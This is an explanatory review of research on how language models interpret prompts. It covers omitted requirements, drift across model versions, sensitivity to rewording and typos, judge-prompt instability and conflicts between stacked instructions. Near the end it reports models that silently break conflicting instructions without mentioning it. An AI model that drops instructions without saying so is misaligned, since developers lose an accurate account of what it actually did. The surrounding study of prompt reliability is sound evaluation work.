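In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured what models do about requirements that a prompt omits. They call a prompt underspecified if it leaves out something essential, so that several acceptable but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. In their example, a travel assistant's system prompt asks for a friendly tone and forbids bookings but doesn't mention visas or the weather. A user who asks about a week in China in July may or may not be told about the entry requirements.

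The team drew up 20 requirements for each of three tasks: advising travellers, writing product descriptions and explaining code. Some came from prompts that developers had published, and GPT-4o suggested others by brainstorming or by looking for faults in smaller models' output. Human annotators helped choose the important ones. Each test prompt contained 10 of the 20 requirements for its task, rotated so that each appeared equally often. This let the team compare how often a model met the same requirement with and without an explicit instruction. A short program or an LLM judged each output, and the LLM judges agreed with people 95.6% of the time on a sample.

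They tested Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini. Omitting a requirement lowered the rate at which the models met it by 22.6% on average and 93.1% in the worst case. Yet in 41.1% of cases the models met an omitted requirement at least 98% of the time. The models did best on format requirements (70.7%), such as starting with a summary, probably because developers train models for these in general. They did much worse on requirements that apply only in certain circumstances (22.9%), such as giving a warning about the weather. The shop's questions about returns and discount codes are of this kind.

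When the rest of the prompt changed, the models' success also varied more than twice as much on requirements the prompt omitted as on those it stated. If an assistant mentions visas in testing without being told to, a later edit to an unrelated sentence may stop it from doing so.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025. o3-mini filled about a fifth more of the gaps than Llama 3.3, and newer models may well fill more. But the team chose the study's requirements because an outsider could recognise them as sensible. A shop decides for itself whether tax counts towards the 50, and a more capable model has no better way to determine that.

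Yang and colleagues also found that deliberately leaving requirements out of a prompt can improve results. They searched for the combination of stated requirements that led Llama 3.3 to meet as many of the 20 as possible, including those left unstated. The resulting prompts did 3.8% better on average than prompts with 19 requirements, and were more than 40% shorter. They found these combinations by running the model on trial prompts, and the results hold for that model.

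### The same prompt under a new model

If the LLM is the prompt's interpreter, then a new version of the model is a new interpreter. Programming languages get new interpreters and compilers too, but these have to follow the language's specification. A new Java compiler, for example, has to give old code the meaning that the specification assigns to it. No such standard applies to how an updated model interprets existing prompts.

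People have reported prompts that stopped working after an update since the early years of ChatGPT. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2024) covered the subject, and *(Why) is my prompt getting worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2024) discussed how to test for it. Both papers concern models that are now obsolete.

Yang and colleagues separated the requirements a prompt states from those it omits, and ran the same prompts on three successive versions of GPT-4o and on Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3. Most results stayed level or improved from one version to the next, but 22.9% got worse. Results dropped by more than 20% for 5.9% of omitted requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. Product descriptions from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o were 48% less likely to be easy to skim and 14% less likely to mention customer support than those from the May version.

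Omitting a requirement from a prompt closely resembles relying on undefined behaviour in C. Where the C standard imposes no requirement, a program may work for years and then fail under a new compiler, through no fault of the compiler's developers. Stating a requirement in a prompt is formally no safer, since no standard covers that either, but stated requirements held up better in the experiment. The prompt's writer can observe that clear wording has an effect but can't rely on it.

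Developers can keep the model constant by requesting a dated version for as long as the provider offers it, or by running an open-weight model themselves. They still have to test the prompt to find out what the model does with it.

### Dijkstra's objection and Syme's reply

The best-known case against instructing computers in ordinary language is Dijkstra's short note *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979), often cited as EWD667. Dijkstra was replying to people who blamed computers for obeying instructions that contained an obvious mistake. They hoped for more sensible machines that would accept plain English or Dutch and so take over part of the programmer's work.

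Dijkstra doubted that the programmer's work would shrink, because communication between people and machines is itself work, and a badly chosen boundary between them can add to the load on both sides. His main argument was that a person can manipulate a formal text correctly by following a few simple rules, and that these rules exclude all sorts of nonsense that is almost impossible to keep out of ordinary prose. He thought the "naturalness" of our native tongues was simply the ease with which we can use them to make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

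He supported this with a short history of mathematics, in which the Greeks got stuck because they relied on words and pictures, and progress resumed with the symbols of Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole. That history is open to dispute, since Euclid was quite rigorous with words and pictures, but the point about rules doesn't depend on it. A programmer may replace `total > 50` with `50 < total` in any program because a rule allows it. No such rule covers changing "Delivery is free on orders over 50" to "Only orders over 50 get free delivery" in a prompt, so the prompt's author has to test the change.

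Dijkstra also credited the programming languages of his day with turning many silly mistakes into error messages instead of wrong answers. Modern models have given his opponents much of what they wanted on this point. If a C programmer types `totl` for `total`, the compiler stops with an error, while a model given "free on ordrs ovr 50" will almost certainly interpret it as intended. But a model accepts a delivery policy that makes no sense just as readily, and the author gets a fluent reply where a compiler might have reported an error.

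Don Syme, a principal researcher at GitHub Next, answered Dijkstra in August 2025 with *On Natural Language Programming*, which argues that well-written natural language can now guide computers, repeatedly, through tasks that matter to people. He asks whether a "Clarity Supremacy" should replace the "Symbolic Supremacy". His follow-up, *What Kind of Programming is Natural Language Programming?* (2025), compares the practice to constraint programming, in which the programmer states the conditions a solution must meet and the computer finds one. On this view, much of what critics call ambiguity is useful generality, and programming well often means specifying less.

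This describes much prompting fairly well. The shop does not care how the assistant words its greeting, and a prompt that dictated the wording would be worse. Like a constraint solver, an LLM can return any solution that meets the conditions, but it may also return something that violates them, which a correctly working solver never does.

Others defend natural language by arguing that software has always started with it. Brooker (2025), in *On the success of ‘natural language programming’*, observes that customers and managers describe what they want loosely, and that developers resolve the ambiguities by using common sense and asking questions. LLMs let the computer take part in this exchange, and he regards the repeated corrections as the way a specification develops, whereas critics see them as a series of failures. *Dijkstra would’ve (incorrectly) HATED vibe-coding* adds that many business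 applications have no clear standard of correctness until people have built and used them, unlike the sorting algorithms and operating systems that early computer scientists worked on.

Both replies are strongest when the conversation ends in code. The developer and the model go back and forth until they have a program, which has a semantics and which someone can read. When a prompt runs in front of customers, the developer takes no part in the conversation, and the model interprets the delivery rule anew each time.

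Syme and Dijkstra are largely answering different questions. Dijkstra asked how a person can be sure of a text's consequences before a machine acts on it, and Syme's case offers no substitute for formal rules there. Syme asks whether clear prose works in practice, and for many tasks it plainly does, which Dijkstra did not expect. He took comfort in the suspicion that machines programmed in our native tongues would be "as damned difficult to make as they would be to use", and he was right that they would be difficult to make.

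They actually disagree about which of the two ways of giving instructions should be the normal one, which depends on how often people need to be sure. Brooker agrees with Syme about the future of programming, but he has written about a bug that programmers introduced by following an ambiguous English description of Paxos, a method for keeping several computers in agreement. He expects programmers to keep using formal languages such as Rust and SQL where an exact answer matters, and warns that in such cases it may not be obvious that the current answer is wrong.

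## How much behaviour changes when only the wording changes

Rewording a prompt may change a model's behaviour even when the meaning stays the same. Researchers call the size of this change prompt sensitivity. They usually measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, because the percentage of correct answers is easy to compare between wordings. Their estimates range from almost nothing to most of a model's score, depending on the model, the kind of rewording and how the researchers graded the replies.

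### The first large measurements

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2024), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the formatting of their prompts, such as capital letters, spaces and the separator between a label and its text. For example, `Question:` might become `QUESTION -`. Each prompt contained a few solved examples. For Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from 2023, accuracy on the same task differed by as much as 76 percentage points between two formats that any reader would treat as equivalent.

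In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues paraphrased task instructions and analysed 6.5 million evaluations covering 20 models and 39 tasks. The choice of paraphrase changed the models' scores and often their ranking, so the team called on researchers to test models with many prompts rather than one.

The models in both studies are now obsolete, and developers have since trained models on a much wider range of phrasings. Many people assumed that the problem would disappear in larger and newer models, but few studies tested this because most of the work on prompt sensitivity used small open-weight models.

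### Fifteen ways to alter a question

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested the assumption on two commercial models and six open-weight ones. Their study, which they updated in October 2026, applied 15 kinds of change to the questions in existing benchmarks. The changes fall into four groups:

- Word-level changes add typos or extra spaces, split or merge words, or remove common words such as "of" and "to".
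- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing has GPT-4o reword the question by changing its vocabulary, changing its grammar, or without any restriction.

The typos were much denser than in an ordinary careless message, because every word had a 50% chance of getting some.

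A reworded question is a fair test only if it still has the same answer. Romanou and colleagues counted a change as preserving the meaning if the correct answer stayed the same and the question kept all the information needed to find it. They looked most closely at typos, missing common words, merged words and split words. They used GPT-5 to check 2,400 questions altered in these ways, and it flagged only five as having lost something essential. Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and GPT-5's judgements matched theirs 94% of the time. The few changes that failed to preserve the meaning affected a critical phrase, such as "greater than". Three annotators also rated GPT-4o's paraphrases from 1 to 5, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5.

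The four groups of changes matter to different people, because in a deployed assistant most typos come from customers, while the author of the system prompt is more likely to paraphrase.

### Results for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5

The main tests used six sets of multiple-choice questions, ranging from school science to graduate-level physics, chemistry and biology. Claude Opus 4.5 ran at temperature 0 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. On the original questions, Claude answered 78.64% correctly and GPT-5 73.97%. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost under each change. A minus sign means accuracy rose.

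| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4.28 | 9.32 |
| Common words removed | 4.56 | 8.34 |
| Runs of extra spaces | 6.49 | 4.50 |
| Words merged | 1.92 | 3.78 |
| Words split | 1.90 | 3.55 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.19 | 3.68 |
| Quotation marks at both ends | 1.87 | 0.77 |
| Spaces at both ends | −1.46 | −0.83 |
| Line breaks at both ends | −1.00 | 0.11 |
| Persona | 0.96 | 4.01 |
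| Emotional phrase | 0.59 | 4.07 |
| Explanatory paraphrase | 1.56 | 4.75 |
| Paraphrase: vocabulary | 0.08 | 4.83 |
| Paraphrase: grammar | 0.38 | 5.66 |
| Paraphrase: unrestricted | −0.07 | 4.55 |

Paraphrasing hardly affected Claude's average score. None of the six open-weight models lost more than 1.2 points when the prompt contained no solved examples, and Llama 3.1 8B gained up to 3.2. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's paraphrases may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. If so, paraphrases written by people could lower scores more.

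GPT-5 is the exception, as it lost about five points under every kind of paraphrase. But its losses were oddly uniform. Ten of the 15 changes lowered its score by 3.5 to 5.7 points, whether they reworded the whole question or only put spaces around the punctuation. The researchers ran each condition only once, so it is unclear how much of this would recur. The average loss also depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. When the researchers resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval for GPT-5's largest paraphrasing loss ran from 0.69 to 12.35 points.

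They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning because many evaluations use that setting to save computing time. They expect the model to do better when it reasons longer, but a separate experiment with Claude suggests that reasoning might not help much with this problem. Typos, missing words and extra spaces lowered Claude's accuracy by 2.79 points when it answered directly and by 2.38 points when it first reasoned step by step.

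Padding the prompt with quotation marks at both ends cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 43.48% to 21.87%, and Qwen3 8B's from 78.50% to 62.03%. The smaller Qwen3 4B lost only about seven points, so size alone does not explain the difference. Two changes together usually did more harm than one, and for Qwen3 8B the order of the changes affected the result. Because the same change hurt some models more than others, even one change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

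Scores fell most when models had to write code. With word-level changes in the prompt, Qwen3 32B's score on a set of Python exercises fell from 37.20% to 0.92%. Its programs often still contained the intended logic, but the model had copied the broken words into them, producing lines such as `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, which Python rejects.

### Separating hard questions from unstable ones

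A comparison of average accuracy can miss changes in individual answers, as Rabanser and colleagues' rewording score can. Romanou and colleagues therefore also measured how often answers to the same question switched between right and wrong.

Let Y be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. With D for the question and P for the wording, the variance of Y splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

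For each question, the model answers some share of the wordings correctly, and the first part is how much this share varies between questions. It is large when some questions are reliably easy and others reliably hard. The second part is the variation between wordings of the same question, averaged over all questions. The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total.

Suppose a model answers four questions, each in four wordings:

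| Question | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | right | 1 |
| B | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0 |
| C | right | right | right | wrong | 0.75 |
| D | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | 0.25 |

A quantity that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p). Half of the 16 answers are right, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Questions A and B add nothing to the variance due to wording, because their answers are always right or always wrong. C and D each have a variance of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The variance due to wording is the average over the four questions, (0 + 0 + 0.1875 + 0.1875) / 4 = 0.09375. Brittleness is therefore 0.09375 / 0.25, or 37.5%. The remaining variance of 0.15625 comes from differences in difficulty between the questions.

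The model scores exactly 50% with every wording in this example. A researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that the wording had no effect, although for half of the questions it determines whether the model answers correctly.

Brittleness was above 25% for the two commercial models and about 50% for most of the open-weight ones. A model can have high brittleness even if few of its answers change with the wording, because brittleness is a share of the total variance and a very accurate model has little variance. For example, a model might always get 98 out of 100 questions right and get each of the other two right in half of the wordings. Its total variance would be 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, of which wording would account for 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, so its brittleness would be just over 50%. Romanou and colleagues give a similar explanation for the high brittleness on two benchmarks,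 MMLU and GPQA, where they think many models have reached similar levels of competence.

The scores are also upper bounds. With only one run per wording, the calculation attributes any variation between runs to the wording.

### Right answers that the grading missed

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from the way researchers grade replies. Many studies of multiple-choice questions use log-likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers, such as "A" and "B", and treats the likeliest as the model's choice, without using a written reply. This can go wrong if the wording of the prompt leads the model to begin with "The correct option is" instead of a letter. Other studies use software that searches the reply for a fixed pattern or counts the words it shares with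 a reference answer, so a correct reply in an unexpected form gets a low mark.

Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. GPT-4o generated the templates by paraphrasing, so they differed in their instructions and in details such as whether letters or numbers marked the options. The researchers graded the replies with the usual methods where available, and also had Gemini 2.0 Flash check whether each reply matched the correct answer, given the question, the answer and the reply.

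With log-likelihood scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 9B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the LLM judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The judge also made the ranking of the four open-weight models more consistent across templates, raising the average correlation between rankings from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time.

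On the mathematics benchmark MATH, where the usual grading software already recognises different ways of writing the same expression, the correlation was about 0.96 with either kind of grading.

Rigid grading can therefore explain the largest swings in accuracy, at least for small models and multiple-choice questions. It may also explain part of the 76-point gap that Sclar and colleagues found and some of the losses in Brittlebench. Romanou and colleagues told the models to put the letter of their answer inside a tag, and their software read only what was in the tag. With quotation marks added, Llama 3.1 8B scored 21.87%, about the same as random guessing. The quotation marks could hardly have removed the model's knowledge of science, so many of its replies may have lacked an answer the software could read.

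Unreadable answers may also account for part of the drop in Claude's scores. In their experiment on step-by-step reasoning, Romanou and colleagues left out questions where their software could not extract an answer. With those questions excluded, typos, missing words and extra spaces lowered Claude's score by 2.79 points when it answered directly, compared with an average of about five points in the main results. The two analyses may also have weighted the benchmarks differently, so unreadable answers may not explain the whole difference.

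Even with better grading, some questions were answered correctly with one template and incorrectly with another. Hua and colleagues had people grade one model's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark, each asked with all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the verdict was the same every time. The figure was 88% for SimpleQA, which asks for short facts, but only 52% for the graduate-level science questions in GPQA. Hua and colleagues regard this as evidence that templates have little effect on correctness, although at least one template changed the verdict for more than a quarter of the questions.

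A single rewording may change fewer than a quarter of the verdicts, since one deviation among 12 templates is enough to break perfect agreement. But the measure records only whether an answer was right, so a model that gave 12 different wrong answers to the same question would count as perfectly consistent.

Hua and colleagues also tested only paraphrased templates, so their results leave open how much typos and missing words affect a model's actual answers.

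Rigid grading is a poor way to find out what a model knows. In a prompt program, though, the form of the reply can matter as much as its content. Suppose the online shop's checkout needs the assistant to return the delivery charge as a number. If a small edit to the prompt makes it return "Delivery is 5" instead of "5", the answer is still correct, but the checkout stops working.

### When the reworded prompt is the judge's

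An LLM judge is itself a prompt program, so its verdicts may depend on how its instructions are worded. Subasic, Levert and colleagues at the freelancing platform Upwork tested this in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), using five models and judge prompts that researchers already used. Claude 3 Opus wrote four rewordings of each prompt. One rewording of "Is the response understandable?" asks whether the response is "clear and easy to comprehend". People who compared the prompts rated them, on average, 76 out of 100 for asking for the same task.

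The researchers measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts. With the temperature set almost to zero, kappa was 0.89 when a judge received exactly the same prompt five times, but averaged 0.40 across the five wordings. Ten human annotators who worked from the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

Rewording the prompt at near-zero temperature changed the judges' verdicts about as much as raising the temperature to 0.7 with the same wording, which gave a kappa of 0.39. The verdicts were therefore nearly repeatable at near-zero temperature when the prompt stayed the same, but not stable when it was reworded.

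Part of the drop may reflect real differences in meaning. A reply can be understandable without being easy to comprehend, so the second question arguably sets a higher standard. But the human annotators read the same instructions, and their judgements varied much less.

Consistency also depended on the task. Kappa averaged 0.69 when the judges decided whether an answer stuck to the evidence supplied, but between 0.26 and 0.39 when they assessed the quality of a dialogue. The results are therefore limited as evidence against Hua and colleagues, whose judge only had to compare a reply with a known answer. Its verdicts closely matched people's, and on ARC-Challenge the results hardly changed when GPT-4o mini replaced Gemini as the judge. But system prompts often require vaguer judgements. For example, a model told to pass a conversation to a member of staff "if the customer is upset" has to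 judge whether the customer is upset in every conversation.

Subasic and colleagues also looked for a way to predict which rewordings were safe. They used software to score how close each pair of prompts was in meaning, but the score was almost unrelated to the agreement between the verdicts (r = −0.11). All the prompts were very similar in meaning, with typical scores between 0.92 and 0.95, so a strong relationship would have been hard to detect. They also sorted the changes into six types, such as giving the judge a role or rearranging the instruction, but no type consistently led to higher agreement across the models.

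### Tests from November 2026

Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 more recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, with an original and three close variants.

The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and solved every family of questions at least once in four tries. But when Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and variants, the models' average fell to 85.8%. The best score was 92.4%, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

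Much of this fall follows from arithmetic. If a model succeeds on 97% of its tries and each try is independent, it will succeed four times in a row only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴), even if rewording doesn't make it more likely to fail. According to Faisal, the variants change the objects or the layout as well as the wording, and the consistency score also includes failures on repeated tries of an identical prompt. Reading the pictures was a bigger problem than the words, since visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

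Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that were difficult for models. At least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had to get each original question wrong at least once in four tries. The exam therefore can't show how often current models fail on easy questions in general. It does show that a correct answer from one of the best models doesn't guarantee a correct answer to a closely related question, or even to the same question on another try.

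*AlienBench* (2026), also from November, examines a task with no correct answer. Models describe alien creatures, and a panel of three LLM judges scores how far the descriptions depart from familiar features. When the request was reworded, the ranking of the models partly stayed the same, but their scores differed by a median of 1.21 points on the benchmark's scale. The paper therefore advises researchers to use the exact wording of the prompt and not to compare scores from different wordings. Most other tests count only whether an answer is right, so they miss changes in tone, content or emphasis.

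### How equivalent prompts move apart inside a model

In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) propose a reason why prompts with the same meaning can have different effects. They use h for a Transformer's vector representation of a prompt at some layer. They treat the rest of the model as a function that turns h into log π(y | h), the log probability that the next token is y. Two equivalent prompts have representations h₀ and h₁, which differ by Δh = h₁ − h₀.

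A Taylor expansion estimates how much a function changes when its input changes slightly. In one dimension, the change is roughly the slope multiplied by the distance moved. With many dimensions, the gradient ∇ takes the place of the slope:

Δ log π ≈ ∇ log π(y | h₀) · Δh

The dot stands for the sum of the products of matching entries in the two vectors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum can't exceed the product of the vectors' lengths, so, to the same approximation:

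|Δ log π| ≤ ‖∇ log π(y | h₀)‖ × ‖Δh‖

If either length is close to zero, both prompts must give the token nearly the same probability. This could happen if a model brings prompts with the same meaning closer together as it processes them. Liu and Chu observed something similar in an image classifier they trained, where pictures of the same kind of object generally moved closer together until the last stage.

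Liu and Chu found the opposite in language models. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. The gradient shrank across the layers, but not enough to offset this growth, so the bound rose. The bound showed an upward trend in all 11 models they tested. They conclude that the models learn each phrasing separately, with no assurance that they learn all of them equally well.

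The distances for the prompts and the image classifier aren't directly comparable. For the pictures, Liu and Chu first scaled every vector to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. They did not do the same for the prompts, since a distance of 70 would then have been impossible. Some of the growth may therefore come from the vectors getting longer rather than pointing in increasingly different directions.

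A high upper bound also doesn't show that the effect is large. Suppose the gradient is (3, 4) and Δh is (4, −3). Both have length 5, so the bound is 25. But the estimated change is 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0, because the representation moved in a direction that makes no difference to this token. If Δh were (3, 4), the estimated change would be the full 25. The approximation is reliable only for small distances, and Liu and Chu acknowledge that it may introduce errors in functions as complex as language models.

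They also tested the idea more directly by replacing the model's representation of one prompt at a chosen layer with that of an equivalent prompt, then letting the remaining layers run as usual. They compared the result with a normal run of the second prompt. For Qwen1.5 4B on ARC-Challenge, the average difference in the log probability of the correct answer was 2.49 without any replacement, or a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacement a quarter of the way through the model reduced the difference to 1.66, halfway through to 1.06, and three quarters of the way through to 0.73, or a factor of about two. The same pattern appeared in all 11 models.

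This confirms that the differences between the representations lead to the differences in the output, as expected, since a prompt can affect the output only through these representations. The test does not show that the growing distance between the representations matters more than its direction, because replacing the representation removes both.

Liu and Chu's bound tended to be higher for models that scored worse on PromptSensiScore, an existing measure of sensitivity, but only among models of the same series, and each series in the study had just two or three models. PromptSensiScore is the share of pairs of wordings in which one answer is right and the other wrong, calculated for each question and then averaged across questions. In the example with four questions, three of the six pairs disagree for each of questions C and D, and none for the other two, so the score is (0 + 0 + 0.5 +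 0.5) / 4 = 0.25.

Some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:", while others stop after the last option. A model is more likely to continue with a letter after "Answer:" than after a list of options, where it might start a sentence instead. Liu and Chu measured the probability of the correct letter as the very next token, so part of the sensitivity they found may reflect when the model gives a letter rather than which letter it would choose. This is close to the problem that Hua and colleagues identified in log-likelihood scoring. The difference in endings may also help explain why, in all but two of the models, the template influenced the output more than the question did.

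All 11 models are small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and some belong to the GPT-2 family from 2019. Larger models, or models trained to ignore differences in wording, might vary less between equivalent prompts.

Even so, the results agree with those from Brittlebench in one respect. Typos usually moved the representation furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases. Liu and Chu attribute this to the way software splits text into tokens. A misspelt word often splits into different tokens from the correct one, whereas a paraphrase that replaces a few words leaves most tokens unchanged.

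The part of a template where a change had the most effect varied between models. In the two smaller Qwen1.5 models, replacing a word with a synonym changed the representation more when the word was in the second half of the template. In the 4-billion-parameter version, the effect was larger in the first half. The older Pythia models were more sensitive to changes in the second half at every size. Someone who learned from one of these models which part of a prompt was safer to edit could therefore be wrong about the next model in the same series.

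## What happens when instructions are combined

Suppose the shop's developer tests two instructions separately. The assistant's replies are short with "Keep replies under 50 words", and they contain an explanation with "Explain how you worked out the delivery charge". The developer then puts both in the system prompt. In C, a programmer who understands two commands individually can work out what they do together. The developer could test instructions one at a time if prompts worked the same way. Otherwise, the amount of testing grows quickly, because 22 instructions form 231 pairs and more than four million possible combinations.

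Two instructions interact when their combined effect differs from what one would expect from their separate effects. Researchers have measured interactions in lists of formatting rules, in agents and in the system prompt of a commercial product.

### A heading is not a boundary

In C, each function's local variables are separate from those of other functions. If one function calculates the delivery charge, another writes a greeting, and each has a local variable called `limit`, changing one `limit` cannot affect the other. The region of code in which a name is valid is called its scope, and the compiler enforces it.

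Developers often divide long system prompts into sections with headings such as "Delivery" and "Tone". Lin and Liu (2026) point out in *Instruction Bleed* that nothing in a Transformer enforces this division, because each token can draw on every earlier token regardless of headings. They describe headings as statistical hints, which work only to the extent that the model has learned from its training text that headings separate topics.

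Instructions under different headings may not interfere with each other, since a model can learn to give irrelevant text very little weight. C functions can also interfere, for example when two of them change the same global variable. But a programmer can find such a variable by searching the code, while a prompt's author has to run the prompt to find out whether its instructions interfere.

### Up to twenty instructions at once

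In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) tested how well models follow a growing list of instructions. They wrote 24 short instructions like those developers put in system prompts, and used the 22 that a program could check without an LLM judge. Some set the format, such as "valid JSON" (a notation programs use to exchange data), or the length, such as "at most 50 words". Others asked for a particular word, a section with a given heading, or a mention of a year.

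They drew random stacks of 1, 3, 5, 8, 12, 16 or 20 instructions, with 30 stacks of each size, and combined each stack with ten requests for advice. Three models answered at temperature 0. The follow rate is the share of the instructions in a stack that the reply satisfied:

| Model | 1 instruction | 5 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
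| GPT-5-mini | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

With 20 instructions, GPT-5-mini's replies satisfied only about four. A developer could not have predicted from the results for one instruction, or even for five, that this model would do so much worse than the other two. The models' ranking also depended on the task. On mathematics problems the rates were about the same as for advice, but on programming problems GPT-5-mini reached 0.44 with 20 instructions, level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.34.

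### Calculating an interaction

To find out which instructions got in each other's way, Anand and Chattaraj tested all 231 pairs. They defined the interaction between instructions A and B as:

I(A, B) = P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)

P(A) and P(B) are the rates at which replies follow each instruction when it appears alone, and P(A and B) is the rate at which replies follow both when they appear together. The interaction is zero if neither instruction affects the other and their failures are independent. A negative value means the instructions conflict, and a positive value means they help each other.

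Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed an instruction to include exactly three numbered citations, [1], [2] and [3], 90% of the time, and an instruction to name at least two sources 85% of the time. If these rates stayed the same when the instructions were combined, and were independent, it would follow both 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of the time. It followed both in 5% of replies, so the interaction, which is the observed rate minus the expected one, is 0.05 − 0.765 = −0.715.

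A reply could easily name its sources and number them, for example by naming the World Health Organization and putting [1] after it. The model may have treated the numbers as a replacement for the names. The program that checked for named sources could also explain part of the effect, since a human audit of 15 replies found that it had wrongly failed three. But it had passed 85% of replies when the instruction to name sources appeared alone, so it would have to be especially bad at recognising names next to numbers to contribute to the effect.

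The interaction doesn't show which of the two instructions the model failed to follow. It also can't be positive if the model always follows each instruction when it appears alone, because compliance can't improve any further. The instruction to name sources stood out for its positive interactions. According to Anand and Chattaraj, this is because a required section gives the model somewhere to put the sources.

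### Contradictions and avoidable failures

Fifteen of the 231 pairs of instructions are logically impossible to follow together. Nine of these involve JSON, because a valid JSON reply can't also contain bullet points, section headings or a separate summary line. An all-lowercase reply can't begin with "Answer:", and a reply of at most 50 words can't also have at least 150.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a significant conflict on 26 of the 216 pairs that a reply could satisfy, or 12.0%. This is outside the paper's 95% confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6%. Resampling 216 pairs with 26 conflicts would give an interval of roughly 8% to 16%. The printed interval is centred on about 8% (17 or 18 pairs), so it may belong to a count made under a stricter rule for significance. Anand and Chattaraj say that the exact number depends on this rule.

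Some of these 26 failures look avoidable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always followed the instructions to write "exactly 5 bullets" and to include a section of at least two assumptions when given only one of them, but never followed both together. It could have done so by putting two of the five bullets in the assumptions section. A person might also have read "exactly 5 bullets" as applying only to the main answer, in which case the checking program was stricter than whoever wrote the instruction probably intended.

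The random stacks often contained contradictions, because Anand and Chattaraj did not screen them. They argue that nobody screens real prompts either. The list of impossible pairs makes it possible to work out how much of the fall contradictions can explain. A stack of 20 leaves out only two of the 22 instructions. Four of the impossible pairs have no instruction in common:

- JSON and bullet points
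- at most 50 words and at least 150 words
- all lowercase and a line that begins "Confidence:"
- a reply inside a code block and a reply that begins "Answer:"

Leaving out two instructions splits at most two of these pairs, so every stack of 20 contains at least two contradictions. But all 15 contradictions can be avoided by dropping only four instructions (JSON, the code block, lowercase and one of the word limits). If instructions with no contradictory pair among them can all be followed together, some reply can satisfy at least 16 of the 20, a follow rate of 0.80.

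A reply in JSON does much worse, because it has to break one of the word limits and up to nine other instructions, which leaves 10 to 12 of the 20. Even that is well above GPT-5-mini's 0.20. So a model that chooses the wrong instruction to obey can break far more instructions than the contradictions require.

Conflicts between two instructions don't explain that figure either. GPT-5-mini had the fewest significant conflicts, with 36 including impossible pairs, against 41 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 48 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper's abstract attributes the fall in follow rates to conflicts between pairs of instructions, but its appendix attributes GPT-5-mini's fall to the number of instructions. Even a complete table of how each pair of instructions interacts would therefore not have predicted what happened when this model was given 20.

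Such a table also transfers poorly to another model. The interactions between instructions had a correlation of only 0.23 to 0.28 for any two models, and part of that must come from the pairs of instructions that no model can satisfy together.

### Contradictions that nobody reports

If a C program declares `delivery` as a number in one line and as text in the next, the compiler stops with an error. It accepts `delivery = 5; delivery = 0;`, and the language's rules determine that the final value is 0. Someone who writes conflicting instructions in a prompt usually gets no error and has no rule that determines which one the model will follow. In one of Anand and Chattaraj's examples, GPT-5-mini received eight instructions, followed the one to answer in JSON, and broke four of the others without mentioning it.

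Models can often recognise a contradiction if someone asks. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave models two incompatible personas with equal authority. The models acknowledged the conflict in 72% of replies when asked directly whether the personas were compatible. When they were doing a task instead, they pointed it out in 22% of replies, mentioned some tension in another 36%, and gave no sign of it in 42%.

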